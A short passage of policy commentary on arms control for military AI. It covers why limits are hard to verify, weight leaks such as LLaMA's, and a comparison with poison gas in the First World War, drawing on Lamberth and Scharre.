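Checking such limits would be harder than counting missiles, because a weapon guided by AI can look the same as one that isn't, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, so controls on advanced chips would help less once a developer had trained one. A trained model can also leak, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023, soon after Meta gave researchers limited access to it.

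AI may also differ from gas in how long its advantage lasts. Germany hoped that gas would break the deadlock of the trenches, but its enemies had masks and gas of their own within months. If leaders expect AI to give the winner a lasting advantage, they may accept a much greater risk of losing control than the generals at Loos did. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a reputation for superhuman precision and reliability, even an undeserved one, could make governments less willing to limit military AI.
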